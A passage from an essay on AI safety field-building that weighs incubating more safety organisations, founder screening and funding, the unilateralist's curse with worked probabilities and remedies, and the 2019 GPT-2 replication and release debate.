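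A final training run is also only a small part of the cost, since developers first pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on final runs. Two smaller Chinese developers spent far less over a year. MiniMax spent $141 million, including about $32 million (22.6 per cent) on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, including about $27 million (12.3 per cent). So $50 million could have paid for either company's final runs, but not for the work that led to them. Chinese companies nearer the frontier need far more. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Huxiu's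 *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

However, the $50 million line no longer identifies which organisations are harmless, because some safety organisations are now well above it. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, has a $160 million grant, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Even the full grant is too little to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI at training models.

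More importantly, a small group no longer has to train a model to work with a very capable one. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with American models within weeks. In September DeepSeek released a model that anyone may download and use commercially. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on some benchmarks, though early outside tests suggested that it stood out more for its low price than for its ability. A four-person organisation can build tools and training methods on models like these for a tiny fraction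 of $50 million, and its published work may help developers with far larger budgets.

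## The case for growth with strict selection

Some people who want more safety organisations think that the choice of which ones to start matters far more than the number. Joe Collman put this view to Catalyze Impact before it had run its first incubator. Commenting on Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, he separated three claims that are easy to run together:

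1. A great world would have many more AI safety organisations.
2. If many new ones start, the world will be better for it.
3. Helping new ones to start makes the world better.

Collman accepted the first claim and answered "maybe" to the other two. An incubator acts on the third claim, but he pointed out that the first does little to support it. A great world might have many safety organisations because it has plenty of good research ideas and experienced people. An incubator can create more organisations without increasing the supply of good ideas or experienced people.

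Whether the second claim is true depends on what kind of organisations start. Collman thought that their effects could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and that some would do harm. Suppose an ordinary new organisation does 1 unit of good and a rare excellent one does 100. An incubator that starts twenty ordinary ones adds 20 units. If it instead put all its effort into raising the chance of one excellent organisation from 10 to 40 per cent, it would add 30 units on average. If one of the twenty ordinary organisations did 50 units of harm instead of 1 unit of good, their total would be minus 31.

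The founders might also have done more good elsewhere. Collman warned against quickly building a mediocre organisation with people who could have built a great one slowly. He still thought Catalyze's programme was a good idea.

### Why founders choose the easy directions

Collman expected most new organisations to take up work that was already popular, because those areas have the jobs and the sought-after skills. If every kind of safety organisation became slightly easier to start, people would still choose the easiest kinds. He wanted Catalyze to help with the kinds that are hardest to start, for instance by spending heavily on founders with hard-to-explain ideas until funders could understand the ideas.

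Collman thought short deadlines made the problem worse. Founders feel they must have a concrete plan within a few months, which is hard for anyone exploring something unfamiliar. With six months of funding, a founder who tries a risky approach may have no organisation left at the end. Collman considered two years of guaranteed funding a more realistic minimum. He also disliked Hobbhahn's advice that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, because it left out the option of using that year to understand the problem better.

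Funders have seen something like the pattern he predicted. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that the foundation gets no promising applications for most of the work it would like to support, including tracking AI incidents, calming disputes between companies or countries, and building software that blocks theft of model weights. Catalyze's first cohort was more varied than Collman might have feared. But of the three organisations Catalyze later called promising, the one with the most seed money was Luthien, which is turning Redwood Research's existing work on AI control into a usable product.

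Coefficient Giving's remedy is "active grantmaking". Its staff decide what organisation is missing, headhunt someone to found it, and persuade that person to take the money. This comes close to bringing the hardest opportunities within reach. But it takes much more staff time than judging applications, and it can only fill gaps the staff have noticed.

### Habryka and Kidd on whether filters work

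Oliver Habryka also wants many more people to found organisations, but in his criticism of *AI safety undervalues founders* he expected young founders to end up, by default, selling RL environments to large AI companies. A safety start-up's richest customers are the companies whose products worry its founders, so pleasing customers won't keep it useful. Its direction therefore depends on the founders' own understanding of the problem.

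One reader defended such products, arguing that training models to lie less often also makes monitoring easier, because a lie that matters is no longer buried among hundreds of trivial ones. Habryka agreed that some environments might help, but he expected most to resemble an exercise in navigating Wikipedia. A company could describe that as reducing false statements, but he would call it simply a gain in capabilities. Kidd knew of only two companies of this kind that had come out of AI safety.

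They disagreed more sharply about selection. Kidd had argued that a growing field could protect its quality by keeping its standards high. Habryka replied that the people it turns away will often feel they deserve its money and jobs, and will work against the selection process. As they learn what selectors look for, references and polished proposals become weaker evidence of quality. In the worst case, organised groups try to damage the field's judgement so that they can get in. He compared the field to elite universities, which face constant pressure to lower their admission standards and inflate their grades.

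He pointed Kidd to his essay *Paranoia* (2025), which starts with the used-car market, an example from economics. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car. Owners of good cars then withdraw, the average car gets worse, and the price drops again. An honest inspector can fix this, but not if the seller also owns the inspection firm. In AI safety, mentors, training programmes and earlier funders act as the inspectors, and an ambitious applicant can try to win over all of them.

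In another essay, *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out* (2025), Habryka advises communities to turn unsuitable people away before they have invested much, since former members who felt betrayed have made the worst enemies. One reader doubted that anyone could identify unsuitable people that early. The reader guessed, roughly, that newcomers who avoid obviously poor posts are at least 20 times as likely to be a good fit as a bad one, and that early warning signs shift those odds by a factor of three at most. On those figures, a moderator who rejected everyone with a warning sign would turn away nearly seven good members for each bad one.

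Kidd answered from his experience at MATS. Its acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in 2022 to 4.3 per cent in 2025, or about 7 per cent counting only applicants who completed every stage. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100 to 27 per cent. Over the same years, he wrote, participants' technical ability rose on every measure he had: mentors' ratings, the jobs they went on to, and scores on a standard programming test. He felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower its admission standards.

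Habryka pointed out that his theory also predicts a falling acceptance rate, so a falling rate does not show whether selection is working. For example, a test might pass 90 per cent of suitable applicants and 5 per cent of unsuitable ones. With 100 suitable and 200 unsuitable applicants, it would accept a third of them, and 90 per cent of those accepted would be suitable. If 4,000 unsuitable people applied alongside the same 100 suitable ones, the acceptance rate would fall to 7 per cent, and only 31 per cent of those accepted would be suitable. A stricter test would raise that share, unless applicants had learned how to pass it.

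The rise in technical ability is better evidence for Kidd, but Habryka thought technical ability was the wrong thing to measure. He believed that the typical participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of a programme half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He guessed that mentors' ratings were rising because more mentors wanted only skill in machine learning. Kidd called the claim about half the participants incorrect. He largely accepted the point about mentors, but saw it as a strength of the programme.

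Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth MATS programmes gave some support to both views. They thought quality had slipped slightly and remembered fewer outstanding people in the eighth, but also fewer very incompetent ones. A few people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about extinction, though most were very concerned about it. Another reader suggested an explanation that doesn't involve gaming. People who had cared about AI safety for years joined the early programmes, so fewer of them were left to apply later.

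Habryka's measure seems more relevant to the harms that worry opponents of new organisations, because a brilliant programmer who has never considered why AI might be dangerous has little reason to hesitate before publishing a dangerous method. But Habryka offered only impressions, and understanding of risk is harder to test than programming. He suggested backing founders who have shown good strategic judgement in public writing, or who have spent a long time under someone who has, though somebody would still have to decide whose judgement is good.

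### What each screen can catch

Incubators screen mainly by choosing founders. In *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, Catalyze Impact planned to look for people who were altruistic, shared its aims and were easy to work with. Researchers also needed a good record, a strong understanding of AI safety and a proposal that a panel of outside experts found promising. These criteria should keep out people who don't care about safety, but they are less likely to stop a sincere founder with poor judgement. Catalyze also planned to prefer proposals with a clear path to impact and room to grow, which favours the easily explained ideas that Collman thought were already too common.

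A stricter screen would require experience. One MATS mentor struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced founder. But a rule that excludes beginners would have excluded this mentor too. Kidd replied that the mentor had written relatively few papers and had little experience of mentoring when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the most influential people in the field.

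Habryka sets a similar test for people who run incubators. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), he told Austin Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start one, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the area they wanted to incubate. He tentatively favoured Chen's own incubator, Surplus, because Chen had already built software and institutions of the kind it would support. Kidd gave Catalyze three months of funding but noted that two of its three leaders had little experience of founding or growing organisations, so it might have struggled to pass Habryka's test.

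Charters address a later problem, a change of purpose after the founding. A charter can make it unlawful for a new director to turn a safety nonprofit into a model developer, provided somebody has the legal standing and money to enforce it. It cannot prevent careless leaks or research that fits the stated purpose but also makes AI more capable. Coefficient Giving sets a similar condition for companies. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it expects to fund a for-profit only if the company is a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, so this legal form doesn't keep a company from building frontier models.

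Catalyze also offered to help founders vet their investors and board members. Vetting investors is directly relevant to Habryka's fear about RL environments, because an investor who wants quick revenue will push a company towards whatever AI developers will buy. A good board can dismiss a reckless director and stop a dangerous publication if it learns of the plan in time.

However, the same few people often do the vetting. When Catalyze was raising money, Kidd was co-director of MATS, a board member of the London office where Catalyze hoped to hold its programme, a grantmaker through Manifund and an unpaid adviser to Catalyze. He disclosed all of these roles. But if he misjudged a founder who came through MATS, the later checks could repeat his mistake, a problem researchers call correlated errors. Collman had warned Catalyze about a smaller version of this problem, in which one person invents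 several measures of quality that all rely on that person's idea of quality.

Funders can screen an organisation again each time it needs more money. Coefficient Giving offers founders $200,000 to $2 million for the first 9 to 18 months and $2 million to $20 million for the next stage. It advises them to talk first to anyone already working on the problem, and is willing to pay for a new team inside an existing organisation instead of a new organisation. Staged funding can expose a weak organisation before it grows, but not a leak that has already happened. The first stage is shorter than the two years Collman wanted. Founders who make quick progress may apply for the larger sum after three months, which rewards work that shows early results.

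The foundation's stated criteria also focus on whether founders can succeed. They include ambition, speed, technical strength and a convincing account of how the work will reduce catastrophic risk. Experience with security-critical systems counts in a founder's favour, but none of the stated criteria cover whether the results would also help capabilities research. In an earlier funding call, which offered about $40 million and closed in April 2025, Coefficient Giving welcomed even applicants who had barely thought about the call's research topics.

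Habryka doubts that full-time grantmakers can judge such work well, because they don't do it themselves. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the field's main donors have much of their money tied to the AI industry. He was worried about what a crash would do to safety funding, but a donor who gains when AI companies grow also has a conflict of interest when judging whether a project helps those companies too much.

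The oddest proposal came from a reader of Catalyze's announcement, who suggested that it keep an option to buy each organisation later for $1 billion. This would cap the amount owners could receive at $1 billion. If a safety start-up became a frontier developer worth $5 billion, Catalyze could buy it for $1 billion, and the founders would gain nothing from the other $4 billion.

This would remove a motive for the rare, very large failure that other screens might miss. But the $4 billion would go to Catalyze, giving it a reason to want the company to grow unless it had bound itself to close the business or give the money away. The arrangement also wouldn't cover nonprofits, which have no shares to buy, or a firm that could profit from selling RL environments without ever being worth a billion dollars.

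### Results from 2025 and 2026

Catalyze thought it was unlikely to start an organisation that sped up capabilities research, and more likely to fail to have much impact. The targets it set itself before the programme were for at least 30 per cent of the new organisations to raise more than $1 million within a year, and for the organisations together to present at least four papers at leading conferences within two years.

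In Catalyze's 2025 report on its first cohort, the founders estimated that the programme had saved them about 11 months on average, and by the end 85 per cent rated it at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's circle of donors. Coordinal Research, which Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta founded to automate safety research, had $110,000, and Wiser Human had $15,000. Catalyze had picked these three as examples, and it was too early to test the million-dollar target. None of the targets measured harm, although Collman had urged Catalyze to collect as much data as it could on how new organisations fail.

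Some programmes now screen applicants very quickly. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes how a team won funding for a two-week programme for founders and decided to launch it in San Francisco a week later, though they had not yet designed it. In the first two days, the programme had five sign-ups, three of them spam. By 2 December it had 30 participants, and the team had turned away others they thought talented. Finding and vetting people was the hardest part.

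Evidence about harm may be especially hard to collect. Habryka told Chen that people who have made the world worse by founding something have good reason to band together against anyone who tries to show that they did. He expected any large incubator to end up with some founders like that. He had earlier offered Kidd a bet on how the efforts Kidd was optimistic about would look in five years, judged by a small panel of people they both trusted. If Kidd accepted, the panel will decide in late 2030.

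## Does adding actors make harmful unilateral action likelier?

If an incubator admitted only careful, well-meaning founders, one of them might still publish something the rest would have kept private. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it arises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that it makes harmful steps too common even when nobody is selfish or reckless.

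One of their examples is Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the chance grows with numbers

Suppose *N* organisations could each take the same step, such as publishing a method for removing a model's safeguards. The step's true value to the world is *V*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. No organisation knows *V*, so each makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and takes the step if its estimate is above zero. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*.

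If *V* is negative, an organisation wrongly goes ahead only when its error is larger than the harm, −*V*. It holds back with probability *F*(−*V*). If the errors are independent, all *N* organisations hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

This has the same form as the points-of-failure formula, except that the chance of a mistake depends on how bad the step is and how widely people's judgements vary, rather than being fixed at, say, 2 per cent.

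Bostrom and colleagues let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The unit of value is therefore the size of a typical misjudgement. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step is then:

| True value of the step | 1 actor | 4 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 37% | 90% |
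| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 13% |

If a step has a value of −1, five out of six organisations would reject it, but at least one is almost certain to take it when twenty can. At −3, it is very unlikely that any of the twenty would take the step, because that would require an extremely large error. The expected loss with twenty actors, calculated as the chance that the step is taken multiplied by its harm, is 0.97 units at −1, 0.74 at −2 and only 0.08 at −3. Most of the expected harm from the curse therefore comes from harmful steps that could be mistaken for good ones.

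This is only partly reassuring about very harmful steps, because a value of −3 means the harm is large compared with people's errors in judging it, not necessarily large in lives or money. Publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus could cause a catastrophe and still score only −1 if experts disagree widely about whether it would help defenders more than attackers.

The reassuring figures also depend on errors being normally distributed, which makes huge errors very rare. If errors have the same standard deviation but follow a distribution with fatter tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), the chance that at least one of twenty actors takes a step worth −3 rises from 2.7 to 13 per cent. Nobody knows which distribution describes the judgements of AI safety organisations, and the figures for the worst steps are the most sensitive to it.

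One more organisation adds less risk when many others could already take the step. If the action's true value is −1, a second actor raises the chance of harm by 13 percentage points, while a twenty-first raises it by half a point. This count includes everyone able to take the step, whether or not they work on AI safety. If hundreds of academics and hobbyists can already find a certain weakness in a public model, one more safety group makes hardly any difference. A new organisation adds the most risk when very few people have access, as with an unreleased model that a company has shown to two or three evaluators.

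Having more actors helps when the step is good. At a true value of +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back 16 per cent of the time, but four independent actors all hold back less than 0.1 per cent of the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that if one state finds a way to handle the alignment problem and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it. Whether extra actors do good overall therefore depends partly on the mix of good and bad steps open to them.

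### The winner's curse and the case for extra caution

Economists already knew of a similar problem in auctions, called the winner's curse. Suppose that several companies bid for an oil field, each with its own estimate of how much oil it holds. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one wins, and it has probably overestimated the oil and paid too much. The problem gets worse as the number of bidders rises. A rational bidder therefore considers what the field would be worth if every rival had made a lower estimate, and reduces its bid accordingly.

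An organisation that can act alone should reason in the same way. Its decision matters only if no other organisation acts, and in that case the others have probably judged the action less favourably. Their restraint is evidence that its own estimate of the action's value is too high.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious each actor should be when the true values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should take any step whose value it estimates to be above zero. With two actors, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1.

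An actor among the four whose estimate is exactly 1 should expect a true value of 0.5 based on that estimate alone, because in this set-up estimates vary as much through error as through real differences in value. But if it is the only one willing to act, the other three estimates must all be below 1. Taking that into account lowers the expected value to zero, so the actor has no reason to go ahead.

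If four actors each act only when their estimate exceeds 1, and the true value is −1, the chance of harm falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. This extra caution prevents few beneficial actions. If the true value is +1, at least one of the four still acts 94 per cent of the time. But the rule works well only if actors generally follow it. If three follow it and the fourth acts on any positive estimate, the chance of harm is 21 per cent. If only one follows it, the chance is 42 per cent, not much below the original 50.

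Evidence from auctions suggests that people don't make this correction unprompted. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which players bid for an item that the seller could refuse to sell. In the version that produced a winner's curse, rational players would have bid about 3.0, but the average bid was 3.78. In a version without the curse, the average was 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.0. The players could evidently work out a sensible bid, but went wrong when they had to allow for what winning implied about the item's value.

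Psychologists have begun to study unilateral decisions in experiments. Lewis and colleagues ran at least five for a 2024 preprint, *It Only Takes One*, and Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates the game from the fifth on a computer. In the game, a group must open one of two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. The group opens box A unless a member insists on box B, and each member decides privately after seeing an uncertain clue. A simulation like this can compare decision rules, but the modeller has to assume how players behave. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI safety organisations or measured how much their judgements of real decisions differ.

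### How well the model fits AI safety

The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic, because safety organisations share many mentors and funders. If all their errors were identical, they would all act or all hold back, and the chance of harm from an action with a true value of −1 would stay at 16 per cent however many organisations there were.

Partly shared errors produce an intermediate risk. Suppose that half the variance in each organisation's error comes from a source common to all of them, so that any two organisations' errors have a correlation of 0.5. At −1, the chance that at least one organisation acts is then 37 per cent for four organisations, 65 per cent for twenty and 84 per cent for a hundred. The risk still grows with the number of organisations, but the correlation makes twenty of them only about as dangerous as six independent ones.

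Fox and colleagues wanted variety among organisations as a protection against shared failure, but that variety also makes it more likely that one organisation will be unusually optimistic about a dangerous step. The risk is greatest when each organisation acts on its own opinion. If they pool their opinions before acting, variety makes their combined judgement more accurate, because independent errors tend to cancel out in an average.

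The model also assumes that everyone cares about the common good, means roughly the same thing by it, and disagrees only about facts. AI safety organisations fit this assumption better than most groups because they share a stated purpose. But the pressure to show results gives founders a reason to overestimate the value of publishing, which pushes the average error above zero and makes harm more likely than the table shows.

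Actors that decide to hold back may also change their minds. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An actor may misjudge each time it reconsiders, so a few actors reconsidering over many years can pose as much risk as many actors deciding once.

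Publishing a dangerous method probably fits the model best, since the harm hardly depends on who publishes it. In the late 1970s, for example, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that this might help other countries build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine had been wrong.

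Releasing a model fits almost as well, because a company cannot recall a model once strangers have copied it. There may also be more people who could release one than there are organisations. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a version that ran on the company's own computers. Somebody leaked the model itself 12 days after that first stage. Anyone who holds a copy can release it without the company's approval, so an organisation with ten people who can download a model may count as ten actors.

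A public campaign is different because it achieves little unless others join in. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives two small groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, much of the credit for *Pacing The Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. A letter needs signatures, and people who think it is a mistake can refuse to sign. But one group acting alone can still damage the reputation of all the others by making wild claims or breaking the law in a protest.

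The race to build artificial general intelligence is a poorer fit, although people often describe it as an example of the curse. It is closer to an arms race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the term to developers who each believe that their rivals are less careful, rush to build it first for everyone's good, and thereby increase the danger. These developers may be right about their rivals, and they think it matters a great deal who takes the step, whereas in the original model the step has the same value whoever takes it.

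### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a *principle of conformity*, under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act or block alone, until the group no longer acts or blocks too often. They described three ways to follow it, which differ mainly in how much the actors need to communicate.

#### Talking it over

The most natural approach is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. In the rabbits case, a neighbour who had seen rabbits overrun a farm might have changed Austin's mind. A safety organisation would describe a finding to several others that could have made the same one, and wait for their answers.

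Consulting other groups is hard when sharing the information is itself the dangerous step. A group that has found a way to make a model design toxins cannot safely circulate the method to ask whether it should be shared. The group also may not know who else has found it. Even people who have seen the same facts often disagree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly disagree, but we can infer little from this about two directors who started from different assumptions about AI.

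#### Lowering one's own estimate

An organisation can correct for the winner's curse without talking to the others or revealing secrets, by raising its threshold for action. To do this, it must guess how many others could take the step, how accurate their judgements are and how much their errors overlap with its own. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do this properly, partly because the value of a real decision is seldom a single number, and the auction experiments support that doubt. A rough correction is easier. Before publishing something risky, a director can ask why nobody else has published it and seriously consider that others may have thought it was dangerous.

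#### Deferring in action

The remaining approach, "comply in action, defy in thought", changes who decides without changing what anyone believes. To show that even a crude rule can help, Bostrom and colleagues imagined letting only the tallest person able to take the step decide. With five actors and a true value of −1, this cuts the chance of harm from 58 per cent to 16 per cent, the same as for one person acting alone. A majority vote would cut it to 3 per cent, because three of the five would have to make large errors at once.

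Voting works less well if the voters tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, at least one of five actors deciding separately would take the harmful step 41 per cent of the time, and a majority vote would still approve it 11 per cent of the time. A committee whose members come from the same training programme and have the same funder therefore provides less protection than it appears to.

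If a real vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it thinks most of the others would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but the rule helps as long as the keenest actors realise they are unusually keen. Actors can also defer to laws or customs that already restrict a dangerous step, or create a restriction themselves. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

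AI safety organisations could agree in advance to send certain findings to a panel, much as some journals already seek outside advice on papers that might help to make biological weapons. The hard part is deciding who gets a vote. If only organisations able to do the research can vote, those with the strongest doubts may be left out, because they may never have learned how to do work they thought was too dangerous. A group that intends to publish regardless of the vote has a weak claim to take part, but excluding it doesn't stop it from publishing.

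### Would more conformity do more harm than good?

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised the most obvious objection to their principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admitted that the principle could be taken to have the "embarrassing" implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

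The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, published on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, used this admission to argue against the principle. It lists people whose unilateral actions did great good, among them Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It also argues that society already discourages such people through social pressure, lost promotions, lawsuits and sometimes prison, and that finding a better way of doing something is already difficult. A general rule of conformity would add another obstacle. The essay says that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

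The philosophers answered that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggested that past generations may have been so deferential that the curse, by chance, brought them closer to the right amount of independence. It could do harm once that deference has faded, and scientists today may no longer be biased against acting alone, because they win prizes for being first and original. The 2013 version added that humanity may simply have been lucky. If the great bets on science and innovation all depended on the same facts about the world, they amounted to one large bet, and winning it does not show that it was wise.

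The appeal to luck is hard to test, and it could excuse almost any rule with a poor record. The argument about deference is more useful because it depends on how people behave in a particular field. If AI safety researchers already defer too much to a few mentors and funders, as some critics of the training programmes believe, asking for more conformity could make their decisions worse. But, as a reader of the LessWrong essay put it, people can "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Deferring to a mentor about which theory is right is different from consulting other organisations before publishing a dangerous method.

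Another reader noticed that the heroic examples mostly break the model's assumption of shared aims. The Church did not share Galileo's idea of the common good, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Galileo and Ellsberg could therefore learn little about whether they were wrong from how many people disapproved. The same reader thought the unilateralist's curse was a stronger argument within effective altruism, where people's ideas of the common good are much more alike. That applies to AI safety too, at least when organisations are judging one another's plans, but much less when the people who disapprove work for an AI company whose conduct is in question.

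Readers also argued about whether technology has made unilateral action more dangerous. One thought that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, but that some future inventions could end human history. Others replied that every age has believed itself exceptional. Another objection was that committees often make bad decisions. Majority voting does well in the model because each voter is right more often than not, which may not be true of a committee whose members know little about the subject.

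Another objection is that the principle of conformity gives groups more power to achieve what their members want, which is good for outsiders only if the members want something good. The 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could wreck it by withdrawing. If the bosses adopted the principle, the cartel would last longer and everyone else would be worse off. Similarly, a vote on whether to expose an AI company's safety failures would have a very different result if only people with inside knowledge could take part than if everyone affected could. The wider vote might protect the whistleblower, but it would be hard to hold without revealing the failures.

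#### When one organisation can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something the others support. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. Similarly, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto most resolutions.

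The numbers are the same with the sign reversed. If twenty organisations must all consent to a step with a true value of +1, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one wrongly refuses. A well-meant safety rule can easily create this problem. If safety groups agreed to publish a paper only when none of twenty reviewers objected, they would stop nearly every paper worth −1, but also nearly every paper worth +1. Adding organisations that can block a step makes useful work harder, just as adding organisations that can act alone makes harmful work easier. A majority vote avoids both problems better than unanimous consent or complete independence.

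#### Armstrong on where the curse matters

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but doubted that the curse often does much damage in practice. Any large city could probably afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, yet he thought it very unlikely that one would do so over the world's objections. International negotiations already make countries share information and compare their estimates. In drug research, a scientist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch dangers. Market economies rely on overconfident entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless.

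Armstrong thought that the unilateralist's curse deserves attention where society has no such protection. He named rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thought future AI fit all three categories. For extreme risks, he pointed to experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. Researchers defended these experiments by citing ordinary internal reviews, which were not designed for a small chance of a pandemic. There is also little data on such risks, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which makes it more likely that someone will hold an extreme opinion.

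He worried more about large technology companies than small ones, because a large company can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to reverse the effects. This supports the view that small safety organisations are a minor danger. But his reasoning depends on regulators being able to withdraw a small company's product later, and they cannot withdraw a dangerous method after a four-person group has posted it online.

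### GPT-2: one student held back and others did not

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version at first, fearing that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released larger versions in May and August, studying the risks in between.

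OpenAI knew that others could build the model for themselves. On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had done so and would release the result on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this type of model before. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* reports that the project took about 200 hours of work, cost €600 to €800 and used a large amount of free computing power from Google.

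Leahy also published a long defence of his plan and asked for counterarguments. According to his account, quoted in the LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, three OpenAI researchers, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, then talked with him for an hour. They told him more about the possible dangers and how much the company had discussed its decision, but didn't persuade him to hold back. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should already be used to respecting one another's concerns and delaying a release.

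On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of his original reasoning, which is very close to complying in action while defying in thought. The talks also mattered, and they might not have happened if he had been more discreet. A reader of the LessWrong post thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the plan had not been public.

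Restraint was easy in this case, however, because Leahy's model turned out to be poor. His *Addendum* reports results on three standard tests where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released. He thought someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better model, but he agreed with a commenter that his decision was mostly symbolic. Another reader suspected that friendly attention from well-known researchers had influenced him as much as their arguments had.

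Leahy's restraint did not keep such a model private for long. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling also replicated GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and released their version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reasoned in *OpenGPT-2* that many others could do the same and that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI with technical questions, without success, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost at once. Nobody can say whether a conversation would have changed their minds, but a rule that relies on discussion cannot work when none takes place.

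The release seems to have done little harm. OpenAI released its own full model that November, nine months after the first announcement, after finding what Solaiman and colleagues call minimal evidence of misuse. Their monitoring covered public forums and could not rule out secret use by governments or skilled criminals. By 2024, anyone could train a model of that class for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). The true value of the step was therefore probably close to zero. The case shows how easily one actor can overturn the restraint of others, but it does not show that the result was bad.

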